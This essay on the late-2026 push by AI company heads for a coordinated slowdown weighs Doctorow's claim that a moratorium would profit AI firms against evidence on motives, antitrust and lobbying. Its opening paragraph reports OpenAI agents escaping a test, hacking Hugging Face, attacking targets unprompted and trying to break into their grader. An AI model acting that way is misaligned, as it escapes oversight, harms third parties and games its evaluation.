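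On September 12, the head of Anthropic took up the phrase. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. Second, a group of AI agents from OpenAI had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

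He proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with about as much access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Its evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
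3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei thinks the six-month pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to control stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals agreed within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Such support does not guarantee a slowdown. Musk also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but he announced his own AI company four months later.

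President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). At the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but by November 30 Congress had passed no new law. That day Amodei outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the proposal's main requirements as risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block the training or release of a model. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

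### A race that nobody can afford to leave

Doctorow had said in his Washington speech that a ban on ending the world would cost the AI companies nothing. Four days after Amodei's first essay, he went further and argued that a ban would rescue them. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, reasons as follows:

1. Customers can switch from one chatbot to another at almost no cost. At a trade show, Doctorow asked the makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their supplier raised its prices. All of them said they could change suppliers with a click.
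2. A company therefore can't train a good model and then live off it. Doctorow compares it to a railroad whose rival opens a faster line alongside as soon as the first track is finished.
3. The companies could end the race by promising not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that. Chinese companies would also catch up, since he puts their freely downloadable models only four months behind.
4. If the government accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone, it can solve both problems by permitting the agreement and banning the Chinese models.

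He calls this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in one place.

In a simple example of the trap, two companies share $30 billion a year, after the cost of serving their customers. If their models are equally good, each gets $15 billion. If one has a better model, it gets $25 billion and the other gets $5 billion. Developing a new model costs $8 billion a year. The table gives one company's yearly profit.

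| | Rival develops a new model | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company develops a new model | $7bn | $17bn |
| Company doesn't | $5bn | $15bn |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $2 billion more by developing a new model. The rival faces the same choice, so both develop one, and each earns $7 billion instead of the $15 billion it would have earned if both had stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that stopped both would be worth $8 billion a year to each.

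This argument is better than Doctorow's earlier ones. He opens the post by repeating his claim that the companies lose money on every new customer, but the argument works even if he is wrong about that. OpenAI's trouble finding new revenue after one disappointing model also suggests that customers do switch.

However, Amodei's case for coordination has the same structure. He says that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether a company wanted to save money or prevent a disaster, it would be reluctant to stop alone and would ask for a rule that binds everyone, so we can't infer its motive from the request alone.

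The terms of the request don't match Doctorow's title. He writes about a moratorium, but Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. If a company spends $6 billion training a new generation every six months, a 75-day wait would stretch each cycle from about 182 days to 257 and cut the yearly training bill from $12 billion to about $8.5 billion. The company would welcome the saving, but it would still be competing.

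Amodei did not ask for everything in the fourth step either. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says he wants export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Those measures would slow Chinese developers down, but an American company could still download a Chinese model. The slowdown could also help Chinese developers. Two waits of 75 days would use up a four-month American lead, unless those developers depend so heavily on American models that the waits delay them too. Amodei acknowledges that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

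The theory also conflicts with Doctorow's account of growth stocks, which implies that a moratorium could burst the bubble. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. If a moratorium somehow eliminated all its costs, and investors then valued it at ten times its profit, as they do Target, it would be worth $680 billion, less than a third of its value in early December.

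Amodei has an answer for worried shareholders. At Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he said that people were using only 5 to 10 percent of AI's potential value, so it could keep spreading while companies slowed down (정, 2026, *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). If he is right, a company could grow for years by selling the models it already has, and a moratorium might well save the AI bosses. But Doctorow can't easily use this defense, because it requires existing models to be good enough to sustain a company, and he thinks they are only modestly useful.

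### Who should want a pause

Doctorow's theory predicts that companies will support a truce if the race costs them money and oppose one if they profit from it. The leader should be keenest, since a freeze would preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei wrote his essay, and was preparing to sell its shares. Musk's company was behind, so a freeze would have kept it there. Google has an enormous income from advertising and could wait for the start-ups to run out of money. Anthropic's support therefore fits the theory well, but Musk's and Hassabis's support fits less well, unless they mainly wanted to spend less.

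In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. At Dreamforce, where he appeared after Amodei, he said that safety was an engineering problem that required no new laws. Doctorow's explanation is that Nvidia's best customers had begun to demand that everyone stop buying its products.

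But Nvidia would lose sales in any slowdown, whatever the motives of the people who proposed it. Its opposition is therefore better evidence that a slowdown would cost somebody a lot of money than it is of their motives. Doctorow used to deny that rules against catastrophe would have such a cost. Huang also suggested that the alarm about AI hacking doubled as a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*). Doctorow makes the same charge, but Huang has a great deal to lose if the public takes the alarm seriously, so his claim deserves as much skepticism as a warning from Altman.

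David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accuses the companies of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that serve the industry being regulated. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules but small ones can't. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue but all the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales.

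This is a good objection to the audits but a poor one to the waiting period, which would most burden the companies that train the largest models most often. Small companies might also be exempt from the rules, depending on where Congress set the threshold. Sacks and Doctorow both suspect the companies' motives, but Sacks thinks the large companies would profit because the rules keep small competitors out, while Doctorow thinks they would profit because the rules let them stop spending.

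In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would prove they were seeking regulatory capture. The table shows why a refusal wouldn't prove this. A company that stops alone earns $5 billion instead of $7 billion and doesn't end the race, so even one that sincerely wants a slowdown might refuse.

The companies could have met the challenge by slowing down together, but they would have risked breaking the law. On September 18, four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They say the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies entirely on press reports and the executives' public statements. The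 plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance.

Amodei had written that the government would need to grant "a narrow waiver" for some safety talks between competitors. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers cite this as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

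Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had stopped its members from competing on price, although the association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The ruling makes Amodei's request for a waiver reasonable, whatever his motive, and weakens Doctorow's fourth step, in which a government that accepts the danger "must" let the companies stop competing. The Trump administration had not given the companies that permission by early December.

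The subscribers agree with Doctorow that customers lose when competitors agree to slow down, but they don't say the danger is fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Karpf likewise objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. One can therefore reject a private pact among AI companies without believing, as Doctorow does, that they have nothing to fear from their own product.

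### Believers and cynics

On September 17, Doctorow considered whether the executives believed their warnings. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, had just rejected the marketing theory on the podcast *Better Offline*. Newport thinks the executives sincerely expect to create something like a god and are terrified of it. He bases this on what they have said and done over many years.

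Doctorow considers this a good case and concedes that some of them are sincere. But he says the believers share their boardrooms with cynics, who repeat the warnings to make "modestly useful utility software" look capable of replacing a customer's whole staff. Each group thinks it is using the other. He compares this to political coalitions whose members want incompatible things and stay together only until one side's success starts to hurt the other.

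This is a believable description of a large company, and it isn't a complete retreat, since Doctorow had allowed in 2021 that technology companies might believe their own hype. But it makes his account of their motives very hard to test. He can say the believers won the argument if Anthropic delays a model, and that the cynics won if it rushes one out. Because his account fits both outcomes equally well, neither is evidence for it.

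Doctorow's claim about sales still holds after the revision, because a warning can attract investors whether or not the person giving it is sincere. He could make the claim about motives testable again by saying who decides when safety conflicts with revenue. If the cynics do, one would expect a company to keep its safety promises while they cost it little revenue and drop them once they cost a lot. Internal emails would be better evidence, and the antitrust suit could produce some if the judge lets it reach discovery, when each side has to hand over documents.

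There is already good evidence that many people in the industry believe the warnings. Serazio recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Coxon left two months before the share offering, an odd time to leave for someone who thought the warnings were only a way to raise the share price. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees still at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. This evidence doesn't show how much influence these people have over the executives who decide.

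### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

The safety movement's criticism of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement's warnings are advertising for AI companies. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction. The center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

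The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers are unlikely to have been trying to help Anthropic sell its shares, since they called the company unsafe before its IPO.

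The shares rose 17 percent on their first day anyway. Doctorow could fairly take this as support for his view that warnings of catastrophe don't put investors off. The statement may even have reassured some of them, since accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI implies that it might succeed. But we can't separate the statement's effect on one day's price from the effect of everything else investors had learned that week.

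Karpf points out that Anthropic was boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. That claim was probably more useful for selling shares than the doom warnings were. AI could be worth that much only if it did a large part of the work that people are now paid to do. This supports Doctorow's original account of the sales pitch, in which investors are paying for the replacement of workers, and Anthropic could make that pitch without mentioning extinction.

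Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. Evaluators have begun working inside the company, and Amodei wrote in November that it had postponed some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These steps count against a purely cynical reading, although the delay may also have freed computing capacity for paying customers when Anthropic was short of it.

OpenAI also appeared to give something up. Altman said in September that the company wouldn't go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. A company that issued warnings to raise its share price would presumably want to sell shares while the warnings were getting attention. But OpenAI's revenue was disappointing, so it also had a financial reason to wait.

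The best evidence on the other side is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause by itself under certain conditions, which the organizers of the November statement hold against it. The company's position in the table explains the decision, because pausing alone would have lost it customers to rivals, but that was equally true when it made the promise. Keeping the promise became more expensive as the company grew, so the withdrawal looks like what we would expect if commercial interests usually win. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself, at a time when stopping would ruin its shareholders.

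Anthropic's private lobbying was also milder than its public essays. On October 16, *Politico* published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

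The leaked bill is awkward for Anthropic, but it also doesn't fit Doctorow's moratorium theory very well. A company that wanted the government to force a truce on the industry would have written a strict bill that made it easy to stop rivals from training new models, while this bill would have made it difficult to stop anyone. Nor does the bill fit Sacks's charge very well, since light rules do little to keep small companies out.

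Berkowitz suggests a motive that better fits the call for a slowdown. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. By asking for regulation first, the companies had a chance to get rules they could accept. Amodei could have had this motive and still been frightened of what his company was building.

His November outline, published six weeks after the leak, goes further than the bill by letting the government block training as well as releases. He may have changed his mind, or he may be responding to the criticism. The wording of the revised bill will be better evidence of his position than either essay, especially if it still requires the government to prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent before it can stop anyone.
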